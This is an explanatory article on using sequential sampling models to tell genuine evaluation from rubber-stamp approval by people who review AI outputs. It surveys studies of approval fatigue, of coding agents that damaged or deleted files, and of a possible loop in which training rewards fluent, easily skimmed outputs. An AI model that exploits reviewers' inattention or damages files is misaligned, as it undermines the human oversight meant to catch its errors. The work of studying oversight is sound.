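# Detecting rubber-stamp approval by human reviewers of AI outputs with sequential sampling models

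## Why an approval does not show that anyone evaluated the output

Organisations that use artificial intelligence often have a person approve or reject what the system produces. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and companies that build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by acting on a computer themselves) usually have the agent ask for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. This oversight depends on people evaluating what they approve. An approval is poor evidence that they did, because the record is the same whether the reviewer studied the output or clicked without reading it. Sequential sampling models, which come from cognitive psychology, describe a decision as evidence that builds up over time until it reaches a threshold. These models use the time a decision took as well as its outcome, so they might help distinguish considered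 approvals from automatic ones.

People review AI outputs in two settings. In the workplace setting, a reviewer decides whether an AI system's output or proposed action goes ahead, as when a programmer accepts an agent's code or an office worker lets an agent send an email. A wrong approval here causes harm directly. In the training setting, the reviewer is an annotator, who labels or compares outputs so that developers can train a model on the answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators say which of two responses they prefer, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and developers then adjust the language model until it scores well on those predictions. A careless label does no immediate harm, but it trains the reward model on false information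 about what people want.

Workplace approvals can also become training data. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever reads fluently, developers count those approvals as successes, and training then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They have not measured this risk, but each step is plausible, and the loop could arise without bad intentions.

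### Rubber-stamping, justified trust and skill

Rubber-stamping is approval that depends little or not at all on the output's quality, whereas genuine evaluation produces a verdict that does depend on it. A single approval cannot show which took place, because this dependence is only visible across many outputs, some good and some flawed. Effort and motive are not part of either definition, so a conscientious reviewer can rubber-stamp without knowing it if the screen omits information they need to spot a fault.

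Justified trust is easy to confuse with rubber-stamping. For example, a developer may use a coding agent that has written hundreds of tests without a serious mistake and runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. The developer then has good reason to expect the next change to be fine and to look at it only briefly. This brief review is still an evaluation, though one that starts from a favourable opinion, if a glaring fault would stop the approval, but the approval is a rubber stamp if nothing in the output could stop it. Rubber-stamping may be a sensible policy, but an auditor learns nothing about the output from such an approval beyond what the agent's track record already showed.

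Differences in skill also make review time misleading. An experienced programmer may see in four seconds that a command would wipe the wrong folder, while a novice takes a minute and still misses it. The novice took longer, but only the programmer's verdict depended on the command's quality.

Annotators pose a further difficulty because many of the questions they are asked have no agreed right answer. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. In their analysis of existing data, dropping the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those annotators may have clicked at random, a problem that calls for better annotators. But others may have read every word and made up a view on the spot, in which case the question needs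 to be improved.

### Reviewers of AI-written code

Open-source software projects keep a public record of review decisions. A contributor proposes a change as a "pull request", and a reviewer approves it, asks for changes or leaves comments without a verdict. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used this record to study whether people relax as they gain experience with AI agents. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests submitted by coding agents to projects on the hosting site GitHub over about seven months. They then compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half, using 11,429 reviews in total.

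Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the remaining reviews were comments without a verdict. When Yu and colleagues pooled all reviews and sorted them into ten steps of experience, approval rose from 27.9% at the first step to 42.4% at the last. Among individual reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change.

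Reviewers also wrote less. Comments attached to specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review at the first step of experience to 0.79 at the last, and the number of words in them fell by 28%. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that interval includes the time the request sat in a queue, so it gives almost no information about how long anyone spent reading.

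The rise differed between agents, as Yu and colleagues' figures show:

| Agent | Repeat reviewers | Approval rate, earlier half | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's interval excludes zero. The groups for Codex and Cursor are so small that a sizeable rise or fall would fit the data. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, the average rise was around nine points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin. Yu and colleagues take this as a hint that the change lies in the reviewers rather than in any one agent's code, but the comparison rests on only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

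Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval rates. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserved more approval (calibrated trust). They may have faced a growing backlog, which delayed their reviews and tended to lead to approval. Or they may have become habituated, inspecting less after a long run of uneventful reviews. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because of the reviewers' comments. They argue that people who had merely raised their opinion of an agent would approve more often but inspect just as closely. The reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most, with a rank correlation of −0.56.

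That inference looks too strong. Review comments mostly point out problems, so reviewers given output with fewer problems will approve more and comment less, even if they read every line. The same correlation would therefore appear if their trust were well calibrated. Well-calibrated reviewers would also have reason to give less attention to a source that has proved reliable, and Yu and colleagues concede that some of the drop in effort may be rational.

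Their other checks rule out some explanations for the rise in approvals, but not all of them. The size of the pull requests stayed flat, so reviewers were not just getting smaller changes, though a change of the same size can be better written. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which rules out reviewers becoming more lenient in general. But improvements in the agents would produce the same contrast, and all four agents were updated during the year. A regression for each reviewer links the rise to the number of reviews done rather than the date, but the two increase together for any one person and are hard to separate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the study has no measure of code quality. Without one, nobody can tell whether the reviewers' verdicts stopped depending on that quality.

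### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

Permission prompts require much quicker decisions. A coding agent may need to run hundreds of commands in a session, and many products have the user allow or deny them one at a time. Users who face so many prompts often stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) classifies by cause 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some products call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt did not contain enough information for a sound decision (a few reports fit both categories). For instance, a request to run *python3 setup.py* looks routine, but approving it permits whatever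 code the script contains. Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many prompts that contain too little information drive users to allow everything.

The reports come from people who had a complaint, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is. They do describe two different failures that would look the same in an approval log. In one, approval is automatic, so nobody makes a decision and there is no response time to analyse. In the other, the prompt is uninformative, so a reviewer may decide slowly and carefully and still be unable to tell how dangerous the output is.

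Developers also report approving requests without reading them carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and people probably overstate their own diligence. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may equally reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline.

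A controlled test gives a harsher estimate. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command (a planted error). The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also had no files of their own at stake, so developers at work may well do better, but they would have to stop far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands for their approval to be a working safeguard.

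### Approval rates and review times

The 97% approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, because most commands that a coding agent wants to run are harmless and ought to be approved. If ten prompts in every thousand are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 990. A reviewer who allows every harmless prompt, and catches dangerous ones only as often as Anthropic's testers did, approves about 999. The approval rates for flawless and nearly worthless review therefore differ by less than one percentage point, and a small change in the agent's behaviour would be enough to hide the difference. A low approval rate does not show evaluation either, since a reviewer could reject a third of outputs at random without evaluating any.

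Comparing rejection rates for different kinds of request helps a little. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that people who click through commands can still reject other requests. But users may reject a plan because they want something different, while a command is usually a step they have already asked for, so the two rates would differ even if users gave both the same attention.

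Changes in approval over time are also ambiguous. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on Anthropic's usage data, reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users grant it more freedom. Experience could make users complacent, or it could teach them which tasks are safe to hand over.

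Review time seems a more promising measure, but a short review can still be a genuine evaluation. Mitchell and colleagues propose a warning sign based on review time: if reviews get shorter while the approval rate holds steady, attention may be slipping. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The 34 participants who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. They allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required and 40.3% of those that went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. That is poor protection, although participants may have wanted some of the extra actions. Their verdicts still clearly depended on what the assistant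 proposed, so they were genuine evaluations by the definition above.

Reviewers can spend a long time on an output and still rely on the model's judgement. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 annotators to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, and gave some of them labels suggested by a language model. Annotators who saw suggestions adopted them to a large degree, enough to shift the overall distribution of labels. The suggestions did not save them time. On the main dataset, annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without help and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. The assisted annotators probably spent part of the extra time on an added question about how useful the suggestions were. An auditor who looked only at review time would still have rated them as the more thorough group, even though their labels had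 moved towards the model's.

Approval rates and average review times don't show how a reviewer's decisions relate to the time spent on each one. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95% of outputs and take six seconds on average. Anna slows down when something looks wrong, and most of her few rejections are of flawed outputs. Ben takes six seconds on every output, and his rejections are unrelated to whether the output is flawed. The full record of which outputs each person approved, and how quickly, might distinguish them even though the two averages cannot. Sequential sampling models assume that a reviewer accumulates evidence until there is enough to decide. Fitted to many verdicts and their times, they estimate how much evidence the reviewer required, how good that evidence was, and which way the reviewer leaned before looking. In principle, this separates a quick reviewer who can tell good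 outputs from bad from one who was going to approve anyway. The remaining questions are whether estimates from real review records can show that a reviewer's approvals depended on the quality of the output, and what an auditor would have to know or arrange before relying on them.

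## How the models turn choices and times into parameters

A sequential sampling model uses its parameter values to predict how often each verdict should occur and how long it should take. Fitting the model means finding the parameter values that best explain the recorded verdicts and times. Two of the most widely used models are the diffusion model and the linear ballistic accumulator (LBA).

*A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (Ratcliff, 1978) introduced the diffusion model to psychology to explain how people recognise whether a word was on a list they had studied. Ratcliff pictured the comparison between the word and the memory as a count that starts at some value, rises by one for every feature that matches and falls by one for every feature that does not. If the count reaches an upper limit, the person answers yes, and if it falls to zero, the person answers no. The diffusion model replaces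 these single steps with a continuous, noisy movement. The same picture suits a review, where some details of an output favour approval and others count against it.

### One review, step by step

Suppose Anna has to approve or reject a command that a coding agent has proposed. She first encodes the material, turning the marks on the screen into something she can judge. She then accumulates evidence until she reaches a decision, and finally moves her hand and clicks. These three stages do not overlap, so the response time is the sum of their durations. *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling* (Boag, Innes and colleagues, 2025) describes this strict sequence as a standard assumption of sequential sampling models.

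During the middle stage, Anna's running total of evidence, x, begins at the starting point z, somewhere between 0 and a. Over each very short interval dt it changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

The term v dt is the steady part of the movement, set by the drift rate v. The term s dW is a random change with a mean of zero and a size that depends on the noise level s. Anna approves the command if the total reaches a and rejects it if the total reaches 0. Her recorded response time is the time the total takes to reach a boundary, plus the non-decision time t0 for encoding and clicking. Because of the noise, she could take longer over the same command on another day, and could occasionally give the opposite verdict.

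The boundary separation a measures caution, since a reviewer with widely separated boundaries needs more evidence before giving either verdict. The starting point z measures which way she leans before she looks at the output. At z = a/2 she is neutral, and if z is closer to a, she needs less evidence to approve than to reject. People tend to shift their starting point toward an answer that is usually right or earns a larger reward.

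The drift rate depends on both the material and the person. An obvious fault produces a steeper drift towards rejection than a subtle one. A fault that an expert spots at once may produce almost no drift in a novice. Analysts therefore estimate a separate drift rate for each type of item. For a review queue, they need at least one rate for good outputs and one for flawed outputs. The difference between these rates matters most for detecting rubber-stamping.

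Evidence has no natural unit, so doubling s, v, a and z together leaves every prediction unchanged. Researchers therefore fix one value, usually s, which some set to 0.1 and others to 1. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) gives typical ranges for quick laboratory tasks that correspond to s = 1: 0.5 to 2 for a, −5 to 5 for the drift rate and 0.1 to 0.5 seconds for non-decision time.

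### Why response times have a long tail

In quick two-choice tasks, most response times are short and close together, and a few are much longer. The diffusion model produces this pattern because equal reductions in the total's average speed cause larger and larger delays. With a = 3 and z = 1.5, the total has to travel 1.5 units to reach approval. At average speeds of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 units per second, it arrives after 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 3 seconds. Noise gives every decision a different average speed, and the slow decisions form the long tail of the distribution.

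Response times help identify the parameters because each parameter changes their distribution differently. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, compare the fast end of the distribution (the time by which 10% of responses have occurred) with the slow end (the time by which 90% have). A lower drift rate typically delays the slow end about four times as much as the fast end, while a larger boundary separation delays the slow end about twice as much as the fast end. A longer non-decision time moves the whole distribution later.

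The same comparison can distinguish two ways of favouring approval. One reviewer may start closer to the approval boundary. Another may start from neutral but interpret all evidence generously, which raises the drift rates for good and flawed outputs alike. According to Ratcliff and McKoon, moving the starting point greatly changes both the fast and slow ends of the response-time distribution, while a general shift in the drift rates has a large effect only on the slow end.

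### From parameters to accuracy and speed

With s = 1, the probability of approval and the mean decision time are

P(approve) = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

mean decision time = (a·P(approve) − z) / v

These results are long established, and *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) gives them in an equivalent form. The formula for time divides the average distance travelled by the average speed, v. The total ends at a in a share P(approve) of decisions and at 0 in the rest, so its average end point is a·P(approve). Subtracting the starting point, z, gives the average distance.

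For a reviewer with a neutral starting point, z = a/2, the formulas become

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−va))

mean decision time = (a/2v) · (1 − e^(−va)) / (1 + e^(−va))

If the evidence points neither way, v is zero and the formulas take their limiting values, z/a for the probability of approval and z(a − z) for the time. With a = 3 and a neutral start, a reviewer takes 2.25 seconds on average and approves half of such outputs.

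If a reviewer has a neutral start, a drift rate of 1 on good outputs and −1 on flawed ones, and a = 3, then 95.3% of her verdicts are correct and her average decision time is 1.36 seconds. If she lowers a to 1, her average decision time falls to 0.23 seconds, but only 73.1% of her verdicts are correct. This speed-accuracy trade-off occurs because a short run of misleading noise can carry the total to the wrong boundary when the boundaries are close together.

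The table adds two more reviewers, one who gets weaker evidence from the outputs and one who leans towards approval from the start. All times exclude encoding and clicking.

| Reviewer | a | z | v on good / flawed outputs | Approves good outputs | Approves flawed outputs | Mean decision time, good / flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1.5 | 1 / −1 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 1.36 s / 1.36 s |
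| Hurried | 1 | 0.5 | 1 / −1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.23 s / 0.23 s |
| Weak evidence | 3 | 1.5 | 0.33 / −0.33 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 2.08 s / 2.08 s |
| Leaning towards approval | 3 | 2.25 | 1 / −1 | 99.1% | 22.1% | 0.72 s / 1.59 s |

The hurried reviewer and the one with weak evidence have the same error rate, because accuracy with a neutral start depends only on the product of v and a. An auditor who had only their verdicts could not distinguish them. Their times differ by a factor of nine, so an auditor who also had the times could tell that the hurried reviewer could do much better by slowing down, while the other is already cautious and needs better information or more skill.

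A lower boundary separation produces more errors in both directions and does not favour approval. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 outputs are good. The careful reviewer approves about 907 outputs, including two flawed ones. The hurried reviewer approves only about 708, including 13 flawed ones, because haste also makes the reviewer reject many good outputs. As the boundary separation shrinks towards zero, a neutral reviewer's verdicts approach coin flips. Haste alone would therefore not explain an approval rate as high as the one Anthropic reports for permission prompts. The reviewer who leans towards approval comes much closer, approving about 953 outputs, including 11 flawed ones.

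Experimenters usually change boundary separation by telling people to be quick or to be accurate. Ratcliff and McKoon say the model can explain the effects of these instructions through boundary separation alone, but *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* cites studies in which instructions to be accurate also changed the estimated non-decision time (t0). So an auditor who finds a shorter t0 in a rushed reviewer can't conclude that the reviewer has learned to click faster.

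### Fast errors and slow errors

The simple model, with a neutral start and a fixed drift rate, predicts that wrong and correct verdicts take equally long. This is almost never true in real data. Errors are usually slower than correct responses when a task is hard or people are trying to be accurate, and faster when the task is easy or people are in a hurry. The full diffusion model explains both patterns by letting some parameters vary from one decision to the next.

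Variation in the drift rate makes errors slower, on average, than correct responses. Two outputs in the same category are rarely equally easy to judge, so the drift rate in the model follows a normal distribution around its mean. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate the effect with two drift rates. People take 400 milliseconds and are right 95% of the time on easy items, and take 600 milliseconds and are right 80% of the time on hard ones. Errors and correct responses are equally fast within each kind of item. But most errors come from the hard items, so the average error takes 560 milliseconds and the average correct response takes 491.

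Variation in the starting point has the opposite effect. A person may begin some decisions closer to the wrong boundary, perhaps because of the previous item. Errors are then more likely and faster, since the total has a shorter distance to cover. In Ratcliff and McKoon's illustration, 20% of decisions with such a start are errors, taking 350 milliseconds, compared with 2% of decisions that start closer to the correct boundary, where errors take 450 milliseconds. Averaged over both starts, errors take 359 milliseconds and correct responses take 395.

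Boundary separation determines whether errors are slower or faster than correct responses. When the boundaries are far apart, a small difference in the starting point hardly matters, and variation in the drift rate makes errors slower. When they are close together, the same difference covers much of the distance between them and makes errors faster. The full model also lets non-decision time vary, but this usually has little effect on the overall shape of the response-time distribution.

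In reviews, the timing of a wrong approval is therefore a clue to its cause. Unusually fast wrong approvals would suggest that the reviewer was already close to approving when the output appeared, while slow ones would suggest that the reviewer looked for evidence and found it weak or misleading. An auditor has to know which approvals were wrong to use timing this way.

### The linear ballistic accumulator

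In the diffusion model, any evidence for approval is also evidence against rejection. *The simplest complete model of choice response time* (Brown and Heathcote, 2008) introduced the LBA, which has a separate accumulator for each response. The accumulators race, and the first to reach its threshold determines the verdict.

Each accumulator starts at a random point k, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and A. It rises in a straight line at rate d until it reaches the threshold b, which takes (b − k)/d seconds. The rate comes from a normal distribution with a different mean for each response, so on a flawed output the "reject" accumulator should usually rise faster. The rise has no noise, and the two accumulators do not affect each other. The model is called ballistic because the starting point and rate determine the outcome in advance, as they do for a thrown ball. The response time is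 the time the first accumulator takes to reach b, plus t0.

Suppose Anna reviews a flawed output. The "reject" accumulator starts at 0.2 and rises at 1.2 units per second, while the "approve" accumulator starts at 0.7 and rises at 0.9. With the threshold at b = 1, "approve" finishes after 0.33 seconds and "reject" would have taken 0.67, so Anna wrongly approves. With the threshold at b = 3, "reject" finishes first, after 2.33 seconds rather than 2.56, because the faster accumulator has enough time to make up for its lower starting point.

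Caution in the LBA is therefore the height of b relative to A, the top of the range of starting points. A leaning towards approval is represented by unequal thresholds. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) explains that a response with a lower threshold than its rival needs less evidence to win. The LBA explains the speed of errors in much the same way as the diffusion model. If b is close to A, differences in starting point decide many races and errors are fast. If b is far above A, starting points matter little, and errors occur mainly when the wrong accumulator happens to get the higher rate.

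Brown and Heathcote tested this explanation on data from Ratcliff and Rouder's 1998 experiment. Three people judged patches of pixels as bright or dark about 8,000 times each, with instructions to be fast in some conditions and accurate in others. The accuracy instructions more than doubled their response times but improved accuracy by only about six percentage points. All three made fast errors under time pressure and slow errors when aiming for accuracy. The LBA reproduced this reversal with as many parameters as the diffusion model. Brown and Heathcote fixed the threshold, b, at the top of the starting range in the fast condition. In the accurate condition, the estimated threshold was well above the range. For one participant, the threshold was 673 and the range was 527.

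An analyst can use either model when there are two possible verdicts, and Boag and colleagues report that the models often lead to the same conclusions. The LBA is more convenient when there are three or more, because the standard diffusion model allows only two responses. For a code reviewer who can approve, request changes or leave a comment, the analyst only has to add a third accumulator to the LBA.

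### Estimating the parameters

The simplest way to estimate the diffusion model's parameters takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Wagenmakers, van der Maas and Grasman (2007), in *An EZ-diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, turned the formulas around, so that three summary statistics (the share of correct responses R, the mean response time and its variance V) yield three parameters. With s = 1 and accuracy above 50%, the steps are

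L = ln(R / (1 − R))

v = √( L·(R²L − RL + R − ½) / V )

a = L / v

Suppose that a reviewer is right 95.3% of the time, with a mean response time of 1.86 seconds and a variance of 0.95. Then L is about 3, v is 1 and a is 3. The formula for mean decision time gives 1.36 seconds, and the remaining half second is t0. These are the values in the table for the careful reviewer, who might have produced such data. The method assumes no variation between decisions and a neutral start, so it cannot represent a reviewer who leans towards approval.

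Estimating the starting point requires more of the data. One common method divides the response times for each verdict into bins, from fastest to slowest, and adjusts the parameters until the predicted number of responses in each bin is as close as possible to the actual number. Another method uses every decision separately. The diffusion model assigns a probability density to each combination of verdict and time, and *Bayesian Inference for Evidence Accumulation Models with Regressors* (2023) gives the formulas. For the LBA, the density of an approval at a given moment is the density of the "approve" accumulator finishing then, multiplied by the probability that the "reject" accumulator has not yet finished. Multiplying the densities of all the decisions gives the likelihood, which measures how well a set of parameter values explains the whole record. A Bayesian analysis combines the likelihood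 with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value was beforehand. This gives a range of credible values for each parameter instead of a single best guess.

Hierarchical Bayesian fitting estimates a whole group of people at once. In the version that Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove (2025), in *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, describe, each person p has their own drift rate, boundary separation and non-decision time, and these come from normal distributions that describe the population. For the drift rate,

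v_p ~ Normal(μ + βx_p, σ²)

Here μ is the population's baseline, σ² is the variance between people that x does not explain, and x_p is a fact about the person, such as how many months a reviewer has worked with an AI agent. In that example, β would show how the drift rate changes with experience. The analysis estimates all these quantities together, so the conclusions about the group reflect the uncertainty about each individual.

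The group also influences the estimate for each individual. The estimate for a reviewer with thousands of recorded decisions depends almost entirely on their own data, while the estimate for someone with thirty moves towards the group average. This usually makes estimates from short records more accurate. But an auditor is often looking for the one reviewer who differs from the rest, and if that person's record is short, the method will make them look more like their colleagues than they are.

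## What rubber-stamping would look like in the parameters

A reviewer who approves nearly everything may be hasty, inclined to approve before looking, generous in reading every output, or unable to tell good outputs from flawed ones. The diffusion model represents these possibilities with different parameters and predicts a different pattern of verdicts and times for each. Reviewers can also click without accumulating any evidence, which requires another kind of model. Haste and generosity are compatible with genuine evaluation, since a hasty or generous reviewer can still reject far more flawed outputs than good ones.

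Haste corresponds to a low boundary separation, and an early lean to a starting point near approval. Generosity and the inability to tell good from flawed both concern the drift rates, and two simple formulas separate them:

quality sensitivity = (v on good outputs − v on flawed outputs) / 2

approval drift = (v on good outputs + v on flawed outputs) / 2

Quality sensitivity measures how strongly an output's quality influences the evidence. Approval drift is a push towards approval that is the same for good and flawed outputs. The careful reviewer in the previous section, whose drift rates are 1 for good outputs and −1 for flawed ones, has a quality sensitivity of 1 and no approval drift. Rates of 2 and 0 would give her the same sensitivity and an approval drift of 1. A rate of 1 for every output would give her an approval drift of 1 and no sensitivity.

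The distinction matters because people accept bad advice from machines for different reasons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, they may overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. Overlooking signs of an error would lower quality sensitivity. Deferring to the system could appear as either a starting point near approval or approval drift.

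### Four equally cautious reviewers

All the reviewers in this table have a boundary separation of 3. As before, s = 1 and the times leave out encoding and clicking.

| Reviewer | Starting point w | Quality sensitivity | Approval drift | Approves good outputs | Approves flawed outputs | Mean decision time, good / flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 1.36 s / 1.36 s |
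| Head start | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 99.8% | 54.8% | 0.29 s / 1.06 s |
| Generous | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 0.75 s / 2.25 s |
| Blind to quality | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 1.36 s / 1.36 s |

The reviewer with a head start is the quickest and approves more than half of the flawed outputs. Her running total has to rise by only 0.3 to reach approval but fall by 2.7 to reach rejection. Her approvals therefore take 0.29 seconds on average, whether the output is good or flawed, while her rejections take 1.99 seconds. An auditor would find many quick approvals and a few slow rejections.

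The generous reviewer gives almost the same verdicts as the reviewer with a head start but takes more than twice as long. On a flawed output, her generosity exactly cancels the signs of a fault, so only noise moves the evidence total to one boundary or the other. Her wrong approvals take three times as long as her correct ones. Response times would therefore distinguish the two reviewers, though verdicts alone hardly would.

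Of the four reviewers, only the one who is blind to quality is clearly a rubber stamp, and she spends as long on each output as the careful reviewer does. The two have the same parameters on good outputs, so the model predicts the same verdicts and times for both. They differ only on flawed outputs, so an auditor who had records of only good outputs could not tell them apart, however many records there were.

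A reviewer who can't tell good outputs from bad ones will have a high approval rate only if she is also biased toward approval. When the evidence favors neither approval nor rejection on any output, a reviewer with a neutral starting point approves half of the outputs, while one who starts at w = 0.95 approves 95% of them, taking 0.43 seconds on average.

Haste also does the most damage when the reviewer starts out biased toward approval. With a neutral start, as the previous section showed, a hurried reviewer wrongly rejects good outputs as often as she wrongly approves flawed ones. If her boundary separation is 1, her starting point is w = 0.9, and the drift rates are still 1 and −1, she approves 96.5% of good outputs and 79.0% of flawed ones. Her evidence is as informative as the careful reviewer's, but she decides after using very little of it.

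Speed therefore can't define genuine evaluation, and neither can a high threshold. The blind reviewer takes nearly five times as long over a good output as the reviewer with a head start, but only the second reviewer's verdicts depend on quality. If the blind reviewer doubles her boundary separation to 6, she takes 2.99 seconds per output and approves 99.8% of the flawed ones, because she collects more of the same misleading evidence.

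Of the model's parameters, quality sensitivity comes closest to defining rubber-stamping. A reviewer's boundaries and starting point are set before she sees the output, so its quality can affect her verdict only through the drift rate. If her sensitivity is zero, the drift rate doesn't change with quality, and she approves good and flawed outputs at the same rate whatever her other parameters are.

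A reviewer with positive sensitivity can still approve most flawed outputs if the starting point is very close to the approval boundary. At w = 0.99, a reviewer with the careful reviewer's drift rates and boundaries would approve about 95% of flawed outputs. A very large approval drift has a similar effect. With an approval drift of 3 and a sensitivity of 1, even a reviewer with a neutral starting point approves 99.8% of flawed outputs.

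Low sensitivity may come from an uninformative prompt, such as *python3 setup.py*, rather than from the reviewer. Sensitivity also depends on the kind of flaw. A programmer might have a drift rate of −1 on badly formatted code and +1 on code with a security hole, and a single estimate for "flawed" code would hide that she tends to approve code with security holes.

### The proposal that people start too close to acceptance

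Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognitive Agency Surrender* that uncritical acceptance comes from a shift in the starting point, z. In their account, commercial AI products present fluent, finished answers that take no effort to accept. Users get used to these answers and begin to trust them in advance, which moves z "dangerously close" to the boundary for acceptance. Users then need hardly any evidence to accept an answer, so they decide quickly and skip verification.

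Xu and colleagues propose deliberate friction as a remedy. The user would see several AI agents that disagree, including one that plays devil's advocate, instead of one polished answer. They expect the disagreement to return the starting point to neutral, so that the user has to rely on a high drift rate to reach a decision. They would test this with hierarchical Bayesian fitting, and use eye tracking, pupil measurements and brain imaging to tell effort from confusion.

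They have not yet run such a test. Their only data come from an automated classification of 1,223 papers on human-computer interaction, which tracks what researchers write about and contains no user decisions. They also list three hypotheses for future experiments, about brain activity and gaze, how much friction people can tolerate, and the illusion of understanding that explanations can create, but they do not mention the starting point in any of them.

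The proposal is nevertheless specific enough to check against the model, and the table shows one difficulty with it. Even with an extreme starting point of 0.9, a reviewer still rejects 45% of flawed outputs. A head start alone produces a near-complete rubber stamp only when w is about 0.99, and the reviewer then accumulates evidence for only about 0.03 seconds before approving a good output. If people accept flawed outputs almost every time and still take a while over it, something must be wrong with their drift rates too. The annotators studied by Schroeder and colleagues moved towards a language model's labels without becoming any faster, which a head start alone would not predict, although an added question took up some of their time.

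The remedy, a devil's advocate, also fits the model poorly. The starting point describes a reviewer's lean before the evidence arrives, but the devil's advocate's objections arrive with the output. They are evidence, so they should directly affect the drift rate. They could move the starting point only indirectly, if users learned over many decisions to expect trouble.

The effect on the drift rate may not be an improvement either. Suppose the devil's advocate objects equally strongly to every output and lowers the blind reviewer's drift rate from 1 to 0. Her approval rate falls from 95.3% to 50%, and her decision time rises from 1.36 to 2.25 seconds. She would look far more critical, but her verdicts would be no more sensitive to quality than before. Friction helps only if the objections are more convincing when the output is flawed. A trial of friction would therefore have to measure quality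 sensitivity, which Xu and colleagues' account of z and v leaves out.

### What moves the starting point and what moves the drift

Psychology experiments on why people favour one answer suggest where each source of a lean towards approval might appear in the parameters. In *What cognitive processes drive response biases?*, Leite and Ratcliff (2011) had 18 students judge whether a grid contained a low or high number of asterisks. They varied how often each answer was correct, how many points each answer earned, and the cutoff between "low" and "high".

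Changing how often each answer was correct moved the starting point. In the first experiment, the average starting point was halfway between the boundaries when both answers were equally common, about 66% of the way from the "high" boundary to the "low" boundary when low numbers were more common, and 38% of the way when high numbers were more common. The drift rates hardly changed. Unequal rewards had a weaker and less consistent effect. In the second experiment, they moved the starting point about a third as far as unequal frequencies did.

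Moving the cutoff changed the drift rates instead. If "high" begins at 41 asterisks rather than 51, a grid of 45 asterisks becomes evidence for "high" rather than "low". In a review, the cutoff corresponds to the standard for a good output. A programmer who accepts any code that runs has a lower cutoff than one who also expects it to be secure, and would show a stronger drift toward approval on the same changes. Drift toward approval can therefore reflect a disagreement about standards between the reviewer and the auditor.

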